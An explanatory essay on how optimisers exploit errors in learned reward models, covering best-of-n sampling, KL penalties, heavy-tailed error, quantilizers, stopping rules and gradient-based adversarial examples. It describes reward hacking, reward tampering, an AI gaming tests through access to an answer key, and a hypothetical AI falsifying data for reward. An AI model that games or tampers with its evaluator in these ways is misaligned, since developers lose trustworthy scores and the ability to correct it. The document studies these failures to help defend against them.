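# How optimisation capability affects the exploitation of learned objectives

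## What a learned objective is and how an optimiser can exploit it

A learned objective is a scoring function that developers train from data to stand in for what people want. Developers use one when people can recognise a good result, such as a clear summary or a helpful answer, but cannot write down a rule for it. The function lets a computer grade millions of outputs that no person will read, and a training procedure can use those scores to steer another system towards whatever scores well. Because the function is an approximation, it scores some outputs higher than they deserve, and a procedure that uses only the score cannot distinguish these from outputs that are good. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match its designer's actual preferences, and defines reward hacking as gaining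 high reward by exploiting that mismatch.

An optimiser is anything that searches for high scores. Optimisers range from a loop that keeps the best of a few samples to an agent that plans. Much writing on AI safety treats the capable ones as the main danger. How far that is right depends on what an optimiser has to do to exploit a score.

### A reward model for summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, offers a simple case. The researchers showed human labellers online posts with two candidate summaries each, asked which summary was better, and used 64,832 such comparisons to train a reward model. This is a neural network, in this case a modified language model, that reads a post and a summary and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the network until the numbers predict the labellers' choices as well as possible under the rule

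P(labeller picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

A summary that scores one point above its rival should therefore win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points above it about 88%.

The reward model is the evaluator, since it assigns the score. The language model that writes the summaries is the policy. The optimiser is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which has the policy write summaries and uses their scores to change the policy so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The true objective is what people want from a summary, and the optimiser has no access to it. The optimiser receives only one score from the evaluator for each summary, with no indication of how each sentence affected it.

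In best-of-n sampling, the optimiser is the sampling procedure, which draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. An agent that plans its answer around how a grader will mark it is both policy and optimiser. "A more capable optimiser" can therefore mean a larger policy, a better training algorithm or an agent that plans better, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

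PPO does not usually chase the raw score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had built an earlier summariser in which the optimiser maximised

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where x is the text, y the summary, π the current policy and ρ the original one. Averaged over the summaries that the policy writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. One of the reasons they give for the penalty is that it keeps the policy close to the range where r is valid.

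### Why the score is wrong in places

Training constrains the reward model's scores only on the comparisons that labellers made. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, acknowledges that a large enough model could learn the correct reward function from unlimited data from the right distribution, if only as a lookup table. Real data is finite and tends to come from the wrong distribution. Labellers compare summaries from the original policy, so as PPO changes the policy, the reward model has to score text that is less and less like its training data. Ziegler and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting new comparisons of the changing policy's output and periodically retraining the reward model on them. On one of their two summarisation datasets, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over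 one whose reward model was trained only on the original policy's output.

The labels are noisy too. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes reward modelling as lossy compression of truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one scalar, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score. Features that are easy to measure are preserved best. For summaries, the obvious example is length, and the 2020 reward model did tend to score longer text higher.

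Some errors in a reward model come from the people who label its training data. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 summariser became what they call a "smart copier", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by humans, though not to the first three sentences of the article. They suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. It is unclear whether this was exploitation, since copying is an easy way to be accurate and nobody had told the labellers to penalise it. But a reward model that predicted these labellers' judgements perfectly would also have favoured copying.

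### Adversarial outputs without an adversary

An adversarial output is one that scores highly because the evaluator is wrong about it, regardless of how the output was produced. For example, a padded summary that scores a point too high is adversarial whether a random draw produced it, a training algorithm drifted towards it, or an agent wrote it to fool the grader.

The usual classification of those routes comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The paper separates four ways this happens, and a blog post announcing it, *New paper* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates each with a basketball example.

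- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Height helps in basketball, yet a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6'3".
- Extremal: extreme values of the measure occur in conditions where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the measure by a means that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people play well, and takes up basketball.
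- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own bends the measure to serve them. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, not a party that wants to mislead anyone. If a program draws a hundred summaries of roughly equal quality and keeps the top scorer, it keeps the one whose score the reward model's noise raised most. If PPO pushes length well beyond anything the labellers saw, it reaches text on which the reward model was never fitted. Even Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category includes a case in which a regulator rewards an agent for raising the metric and the agent's own selection then causes the regressional or extremal effect. A policy trained on a reward model fits that description well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes a similar point when it describes a learning system as having an "adversarial relationship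 with its reward function", in which a bug in the reward is, for the system, part of how the environment works.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the regressional case hardly counts as Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure that stays equally imperfect at the top of its range has not broken down. It also finds the adversarial category too broad. Manheim replied that every failure among several agents is fundamentally a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The objection about the regressional case matters for learned objectives. Where the noise is mild and nothing else goes wrong, the highest-scoring summary is worse than its score suggests but still a better bet than a lower-scoring one. Researchers have repeatedly measured the true objective falling as the score rises, which they call overoptimisation, and mild noise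 alone cannot explain it.

### The argument in three premises

The case for worrying about learned objectives rests on three claims, which are easier to assess apart.

1. Error: the learned objective gives high scores to some bad outputs.
2. Reach: the optimiser finds some of those outputs.
3. Harm: the outputs it finds are bad enough to matter.

Optimisation capability does not affect the error premise. A frozen reward model gives a particular summary the same score whoever or whatever wrote it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalise a version of this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition does not refer to a search algorithm. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders.

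Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), while the owner prefers the two rooms (2 points) to the attic (1 point). If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so an incomplete proxy can be harmless. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere is also harmless, because the ranking stays the same. But Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem shows that some change of policy would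 raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but they leave open whether a proxy might be safe under limited optimisation.

The reach premise has to fill that gap, and capability plausibly matters here. A robot can fool the evaluator only by bringing about a misleading scene in its environment, which is harder than what a summariser has to do, since a summariser can write any string. However, reach differs from how far an optimiser moves from its starting distribution. Wahi gives a counterexample with three outputs that are equally likely at the start and equally worthless, though the score wrongly awards one point to the second. One method can raise the first output's probability to 70%, a KL divergence of 0.280. Another can raise the second output's probability from a third to 40%, a divergence of only 0.013. The second method exploits the error more despite moving less, because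 it shifts probability towards the wrongly scored output.

Greater capability can also increase or reduce the harm from exploiting a learned objective. Wahi reports a case where an edited prompt raised a language-model judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, while the system's precision at its actual task of identifying defects stayed the same. This made the score useless without making the work worse. Summaries from a policy optimised too hard against the 2020 reward model did get worse, but visibly, which limits the damage. A stronger system might do things that are harder to spot. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the hypothetical example of policies that are rewarded for novel scientific findings and falsify their data. But a stronger system is also better at producing good summaries, and if those score as well as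 the bad ones, it has less need to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

Does exploiting a learned objective require a highly capable optimiser, or can the objective's errors also be reached by weak systems or by chance? Does the risk of exploitation rise as the optimiser improves? If so, is the cause the optimiser's absolute capability or the capability gap, meaning the difference in ability between the optimiser and the evaluator that scores it?

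Expectations about the second question are old. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted in 2016 that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, and Wang and colleagues, ten years later, offer their compression account as an explanation of why it "gets worse as models get smarter". An explanation of a trend is no evidence that the trend exists, so measurements have to settle the matter. On the gap, the 2016 paper proposed replacing the static reward function with an agent that actively looks for cases where the score is wrong, and added that this checker would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks. If the gap is what counts, improving the evaluator can offset improvements in the optimiser. If absolute capability counts, a better evaluator buys less. (Whether any of this carries over to values that an agent has itself learned is a separate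 dispute.)

### What capability is not

In the three questions, optimisation capability means how good a system is at finding high-scoring outputs with a given budget of attempts, time and access. The definition fixes the budget because a system can find higher-scoring outputs with a larger one without becoming any better at searching.

A weak optimiser with many attempts may well find errors in a learned objective that a much stronger one with few attempts would miss. The policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but it received scores on two million outputs during training. Its reward model for summaries had learned from about 60,000 human judgements. The policy had no size advantage over the reward model, since both started from the same language model.

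An optimiser can have roughly three levels of access to the evaluator. At the lowest, it receives scores only for the outputs it normally produces, as in PPO training. At the second, it can choose what to submit and query the evaluator repeatedly, changing one phrase at a time to see how the score changes. At the highest, it has the reward model's full weights and can calculate which change to the input would raise the score fastest, without trial and error. Each increase in access makes the same errors easier to find. Developers can also reduce access. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, suggests training an agent so that it cannot represent how its reward arises. An agent may also have access to the machinery around the evaluator. If it can overwrite the stored score, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls reward tampering, it can get a high score without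 producing an adversarial output.

Incentive is whatever pushes a model towards a high score. Even a very capable model has no incentive to satisfy a reward model that nobody uses to train or select it, while a crude model trained against that reward model with PPO is constantly pushed to satisfy it. Developers can weaken the incentive without changing capability, for instance by raising β in the formula above so that the penalty for moving away from the original policy outweighs a small gain in score.

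In practice, all of these change together. A new language model is often larger than its predecessor, has trained for longer against learned scores, and has tools that let it open files. If it games its tests more often, any of these changes could be the cause. Wahi's example is a prompt edit that gives a system access to the filesystem where the answer key is stored. The edit may be one line long, and the system may be no better at searching than before.

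## How much selection it takes to reach an error

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest optimiser in common use, and each of its draws is independent of the others. It can exploit a learned objective only if the policy produces an output that the evaluator overrates, so the number of draws it needs depends on how often the policy produces such outputs.

### Counting samples

Suppose that a fraction p of the policy's outputs wrongly receive the top score. One draw misses all of them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The sample therefore includes at least one with probability

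1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each output has probability p of wrongly getting the top score, it takes about (ln 2)/p, or 0.693/p, samples to have an even chance of drawing at least one such output. That is about 693,000 samples if the policy writes such outputs one time in a million, and about 693 if it writes them one time in a thousand.

Few developers would draw 693,000 answers to one question, but samples add up across questions. A service that answers a million requests and keeps the best of 16 drafts each time draws 16 million outputs. If one output in a million is an error that the scoring overrates, the service will deliver about 16 of them. That hardly matters if the outputs are padded summaries, but even one error may be too many if they are commands that an agent runs on a company's servers. Training uses samples on a similar scale. Ziegler and colleagues' policy received scores for two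 million outputs, and two million draws from an unchanging policy would have an 86% chance of including a one-in-a-million error.

Rare errors are enough to cause overoptimisation, even when the optimiser has no skill. For example, a policy might write good summaries, worth 1, half the time and bad ones, worth −1, the other half. The reward model scores every good summary above every bad one, except for one summary in a thousand, which is bad but gets the top score.

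| Samples (n) | Chance of drawing an overrated summary | Average true value of the summary kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −0.26 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

When only the number of draws changes, selecting from ten summaries helps a great deal, because almost any ten include a good one. At 693 draws the average has returned to its starting level, and beyond that selection does harm.

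Changing the policy can matter as much as changing the number of samples. A policy that writes better might produce the overrated kind of summary one time in ten thousand, which raises the number of samples needed for an even chance of drawing one to about 6,900. A policy already trained against the same reward model might produce it one time in ten, so seven samples are enough. An upgrade can include both better writing and more training on the score, so we cannot infer from a policy's greater capability whether best-of-n has become safer or more dangerous.

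The example also assumes that no good summary scores as high as the overrated ones. Suppose instead that one summary in a hundred is excellent and ties with them for the top score, and that the procedure breaks ties at random. It then picks an overrated summary at most about one time in eleven, however large n becomes. A policy that writes excellent summaries more often lowers that limit further.

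### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

Researchers often report selection pressure as a KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, which follows from ranking. Let u be the fraction of the policy's possible outputs that score below a particular output. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection makes an output at that rank more likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the best of n draws, E[log u] equals −1/n, so

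KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 5.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats. If outputs can tie, the formula is an upper bound.

The formula does not depend on the quality of the reward model, so best-of-1,000 moves the policy 5.9 nats whether the score is accurate or arbitrary. Equal divergence also does not mean an equal chance of reaching an error. Best-of-n needs 693,000 samples to return a one-in-a-million error half of the time, which moves the policy 12.4 nats. A policy that produces that error half of the time and otherwise behaves exactly as before has moved only 6.2 nats. The rest of best-of-n's divergence comes from favouring high-scoring ordinary outputs when the error is not among the samples.

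Reinforcement learning tends to use more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same level of optimisation. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, point to measurements by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which it used far more. Ten nats of PPO training is therefore a different amount of search from taking the best of 60,000 samples, which also comes to about ten nats, and a chart that plots both against KL divergence cannot show which exploits a reward model more efficiently.

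### Ordinary noise

Most scoring errors are smaller than the ones in the table. To be selected, an output that the evaluator overrates only slightly has to outscore the best accurately scored output in the sample, and that becomes harder as the sample grows. Whether high scores mainly reflect errors or real quality depends on how each is distributed.

Write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and measure each from its mean. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. If all that is known is that they add up to 4, nothing distinguishes one from the other, so each must account for half on average. A score 4 above the mean therefore predicts a true value 2 above it. With unequal variances, the expected true value is

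E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)].

This is a straight line, so a higher score always predicts a better output. If both variances are 1, the best of 1,000 samples has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. For the best of 60,000, these rise to about 6.0 and 3.0. Selecting directly on true value would give 3.2 and 4.3. The noise reduces the gain from searching, but under these assumptions it never makes more search harmful.

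### What the tails of the error do

Normal distributions have thin tails, so among draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. A very high total therefore tends to combine a fairly large V with a fairly large X, because a huge value of either one alone is much rarer. Thomas and Kwa show that this stops being true when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding a threshold eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Once a heavy-tailed error is large, a further unit makes it only slightly less likely, so an extreme total most likely comes from a single extreme error.

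If V is still normal with variance 1 and X follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom (a bell shape with heavy tails), the expected true value first rises with the score and then falls back toward the mean. It is about 1 above the mean when the score is 4 above, about 0.2 when the score is 20 above, and about 0.04 when the score is 100 above.

Thomas and Kwa prove two results about an optimiser that accepts only outputs above a score threshold. In both, error and value are independent.

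- If the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, a slightly stronger condition) and its tail is heavier than that of the true value by more than a linear factor, the expected true value returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.
- If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

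When value and error are equally heavy-tailed, one of them accounts for almost all of the selected output's score, and it is as likely to be error as value.

Heavy-tailed error is easy to imagine when the score has no upper limit. In the comments on the post, Kwa gives the example of an output that tricks a person into entering a very large number as the rating. A rating scale that stops at ten would make that error impossible.

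When error is independent of true value, selecting on the score can never do worse on average than picking at random, because outputs with higher true value are more likely to clear any threshold. Heavy-tailed error can at most erase the gain from selection. In the table above, the average fell below that of random picking because the error depended on quality, with only bad summaries receiving the undeserved top score.

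### A KL penalty does not cure heavy tails

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty with coefficient β, like the one in Ziegler and colleagues' summariser. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this safeguard can fail completely. If scores under the original policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from error and the true value is light-tailed, that policy may have no more true value than the original.

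The construction slightly raises the probability of a very rare, very large error. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them once in a hundred outputs gains more than 10 points of average score while moving only about 0.15 nats from the original policy. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it gains at least as much while moving about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of its outputs are the same as before, so its true value is nearly the same too. By contrast, if the error is normally distributed with variance 1, any policy that raises the average error by 10 points has to move at least 50 nats.

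Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and value are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the best policy grows without limit as developers lower β.

The first theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. PPO cannot reinforce an error that occurs once in a billion outputs until the policy happens to produce it. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think score and divergence are more likely to both grow under an ordinary KL penalty, which leaves room for real improvement. They consider failure more likely if developers hold the divergence fixed. The policy can then raise its score by making its rare errors more extreme, and can make room for them by giving up quality elsewhere.

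Developers can prevent the failure by bounding the reward, but this has a drawback when the true objective is itself heavy-tailed. In the paper's example, if developers clip a stock-trading agent's profits to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using two open models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and with Starling also 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but Kwa and colleagues judged the Llama text to be the more realistic test.

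Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so another test used the reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring text. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But Llama was so unlikely to write this text that using it just 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The theorem needs the opposite, a large gain for few nats.

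These measurements show no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in the two models. They are indirect, because the researchers observed scores but had no true values from which to calculate errors. The search was also limited, since 1,000 steps cover very little of a space of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Results from two fairly small reward models cannot be generalised to every later reward model, or to rewards such as profit.

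### When error depends on value

Both reward models had light tails, and light-tailed error that is independent of value should not cause overoptimisation. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured overoptimisation in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent, though they say the earlier study's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

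Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* had already criticised the independence assumption. One asked in what realistic situation it would hold, and said that relaxing it slightly would only raise the same question again. Kwa replied that some features of a plan raise its rating because they make it better, such as a solution to a real problem, while others raise the rating for no good reason, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone. He argued that treating the two sets of features as independent is reasonable for a toy model. His co-author, Drake Thomas, expected similar results to hold under a considerably weaker assumption. Both accept that real cases probably violate independence, for instance because more ambitious plans may vary more in value and also be harder to evaluate.

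A natural way to weaken the assumption is to require only that the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true value. A counterexample in the same discussion, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* repeats, shows that this is not enough. The true value is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value lies within 1 of the mean, and zero otherwise. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, a score of 10 would predict a true value of 2, by the formula above. In the counterexample, an output that earns a score of 10 on merit is many orders of magnitude rarer than a mediocre one that the evaluator overrates. Selection therefore returns mediocre outputs, and at high thresholds their average true value stays below 1 however far the threshold rises. (The paper puts the limit at zero. Selection favours the top of the mediocre band, so the limit is in fact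 1, but the conclusion that the gains stop is unaffected.)

The evaluator in this example is more accurate than the one with independent error, since it makes no mistakes about exceptional outputs. It does worse under selection because random error still raises the scores of some mediocre outputs but no longer raises those of exceptional ones. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much selection a reward model can withstand. A developer would need to know which outputs the model overrates, and by how much compared with the best honest ones.

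### Capping how often any output can appear

One response is to leave the errors in place and limit how strongly selection can favour them. MIRI announced one such proposal in 2015, the quantilizer, by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A q-quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same job, ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, whereas a maximiser picks the action with the highest score.

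A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of its base distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. For any cost that is never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base cost, even if the score ignores that cost. If people doing a job cause $100 of unnoticed damage a day on average, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of their actions causes at most $1,000 a day on average. If the score wrongly puts one output in a million at the top, a 1% quantilizer returns such an output at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. The forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* adds that anyone who wants this protection for every possible true goal has to use a quantilizer.

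Best-of-n has a similar cap. Its density at rank u, n·u^(n−1), never exceeds n, so taking the best of 100 samples can multiply the frequency of an error by at most 100, the same as a 1% quantilizer. The quantilizer's average rank is slightly higher, at the 99.5th percentile against about the 99th for best-of-100. More importantly, its cap does not depend on computing power. A developer can approximate a 1% quantilizer by drawing 10,000 outputs and choosing at random among the best 100. Drawing a million and choosing at random among the best 10,000 gives a closer approximation with the same cap, whereas each extra draw in best-of-n raises the cap.

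The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary behaviour carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster and q is 0.001, the bound allows a risk of one in a thousand. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey (2019) considers a teacher who supplies both the demonstrations and the score, and assumes that the score counts the teacher's frequent mistakes as mistakes. Without that assumption, he writes, "assuring good performance is impossible".

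Repeated choices are another weak point because the factor of 1/q applies to each one. Ten linked choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks a whole plan at once avoids this multiplication but needs a base distribution over whole plans. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

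### Choosing how many samples to draw

More recently, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) looked for the right amount of selection in best-of-n itself. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, they measure a reward model's accuracy by ε, its root-mean-square error on outputs from the original policy. This average can be small even when some errors are large. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model with ε = 0.01 might be off by 0.01 everywhere, or it might be off by 1 on one output in 10,000 and perfect on all the others. An error that affects one output in n can be as large as ε√n without pushing the root-mean-square error above ε, and someone who takes n samples will typically get at least one such output.

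The bound that Huang and colleagues prove reflects this. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out a constant, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most about

C · log(1/ε) / n + ε√n,

provided n is large enough. C stands for coverage, and is large when the original policy rarely writes the kind of answer that the comparison policy gives. The first term shrinks with more samples, because a good answer is more likely to turn up. The second term grows, because a large error is too. The best n is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so a reward model ten times as accurate supports between four and five times as many samples. They also prove that in the worst case the harm really does grow in proportion to √n, up to logarithmic factors.

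InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, gives zero probability to outputs that score below a threshold and favours those above it in proportion to how far they exceed it. A setting β controls how strongly it favours them. Like a quantilizer, the method limits how much more likely any output can become. For scores between 0 and 1, the limit is roughly 1/β times the output's original probability. Past a certain number of samples, drawing more makes the method follow its intended distribution more closely without selecting harder. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism stayed steady.

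Huang and colleagues prove that the method's shortfall stays under a fixed bound however many samples it draws, and that with the right β no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. But the right β depends on ε and C, which a developer may not know. The method wastes good answers if β is too large and risks overoptimisation again if β is too small. Accuracy can also fall if it starts above the guaranteed level, because the guarantee only sets a minimum. If the original policy almost never writes good answers, C is so large that this minimum is very low.

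*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods closer to ordinary sampling. It derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score too far inevitably reduces performance, and presents HedgeTune, a procedure that looks for the sampling setting just before performance starts to fall. In its experiments, this kind of hedging clearly beat standard best-of-n with little extra compute. However, finding the turning point requires some information about the true objective, because the score keeps rising after performance starts to fall. A setting that suits one policy and one kind of question may also be wrong for another, as the earlier comparison between one error in a thousand and one in ten thousand suggests.

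### Stopping before the true reward falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from geometry. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function corresponds to a direction through it. An optimiser that starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy also gains true reward, provided the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and moving in the new direction may reduce true reward. The same can happen at every further face, because the direction changes again.

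The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimiser stops once the proxy reward it gains per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. If θ is 30 degrees, it stops when the gain falls below half of the steepest possible. Beyond that point, reward would start to fall under at least one true reward function consistent with θ.

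Karwowski and colleagues tested this early-stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with proxies that blended the true reward with a second, randomly drawn one. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This never happened with the rule and a correct θ. But the rule has to allow for the worst reward function within θ of the proxy, so it usually stops too soon. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

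If θ is too small, the protection disappears, and in the worst case the result is as bad as optimising without any rule. The paper suggests estimating θ from how the reward was learned, or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward. There is no established way to do this for a reward model that scores open-ended text, where expert judgements are scarce and the reward model was meant to reduce the need for them.

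### Why weak optimisation is not a guarantee

All of these methods lower the probability of reaching an error. A proxy that no optimiser could exploit would give a stronger guarantee, but Skalse and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no such proxy exists over the set of all policies.

Their theorem also covers much smaller sets, as long as they contain an open region, meaning some policy together with every slight variation of it. Skalse and colleagues apply it to policies that are nearly optimal under a reward function and to policies that are nearly deterministic, and neither restriction helps. The same reasoning covers the policies within a small KL divergence of a starting policy that gives every action some probability. However tight the limit, an imperfect proxy that is not constant over those policies will rank some pair of them the wrong way round. The two may differ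 very little, in which case the harm is small, but the proxy is still hackable even if the optimiser is weak and stays close to the starting policy.

The theorem does not show how likely a reversal is to cause trouble. Some reversals are harmless in practice. For example, a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward counts as a reversal, but an optimiser pursuing the proxy is unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, nearly all of the imperfect proxies were hackable under the definition, yet the true reward rose and then fell in only about a fifth of the runs.

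Someone who relies on weak optimisation therefore relies on an estimate of how rare errors are under a particular policy, and must redo that estimate whenever the policy, the budget or the reward model changes. The exception is a finite set of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an imperfect, non-constant proxy that is impossible to hack, as long as the policies do not all behave identically. A developer who limits a system to a fixed list of plans could in principle check every pair for reversals, but would have to judge each plan against the true objective.

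## How weak systems exploit learned objectives

Best-of-n sampling finds an overrated output only if the policy happens to produce one. Most other optimisers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. This can make a search far more efficient, even when the rule for choosing is very simple.

### Following the gradient

Consider a score that multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

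s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d.

Suppose all d weights have the same size, m, though some are positive and others negative. An optimiser with access to the signs can raise each input with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower the others by ε. Each change adds εm to the score, for a total gain of εmd. If the optimiser instead moves each input up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only εm√d. The directed step therefore moves the score √d times as far as a random step of the same size.

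With 100 inputs, a directed step raises the score 10 times as much as a typical random step of the same size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the directed step raises the score about 388 times as much. The best of a million random steps on that image raises the score only about 4.9 times as much as a typical one, so a single directed step still gains about 80 times as much as the best random step.

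The directed step follows the sign of the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises with each input. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can calculate its gradient with about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations. Someone who can only submit inputs and read scores can find the signs for a linear score by changing one input at a time. For the image, this takes 150,529 queries, one for the original and one for each input. Neither method requires understanding what the image shows.

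The exact factor holds only when the weights are equally large. If they are normally distributed around zero, it falls by about a fifth, to 310 for the image. If a single input carries all the weight, the directed step's only advantage is that it always goes the right way. A linear score is therefore most vulnerable to a directed step when it adds up many small pieces of evidence.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

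Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied this reasoning to image classifiers. A classifier's confidence in a label is a learned score. If someone alters a photograph too slightly for people to notice, its correct label stays the same, so any large change in the score is error. Their method, the fast gradient sign method, replaces an image x with

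x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the cost that training minimises, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The method takes one step and stops.

With ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, this step made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of handwritten digits. A more complex network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read digits altered this much. GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, gave an example image a different label after a step of 0.007, which is about the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can store.

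Goodfellow and colleagues found that training the digit network on randomly altered images protected it much less than training it on one-step examples. Its error rate on one-step examples was 86.2% after training with one kind of random noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 17.9% after training on one-step examples. The effects of random changes tend to cancel out, so these changes rarely produce the inputs that the network gets badly wrong. A developer who tests an evaluator with random variations may therefore conclude that it is robust when a directed search would quickly make it fail.

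*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a version of the √d result for linear classifiers. Random noise generally has to be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change before it alters the label. If an optimiser can search only a random subset of m of the d directions, the change it needs is about √(d/m) times the smallest one. An optimiser restricted to 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large as the smallest one.

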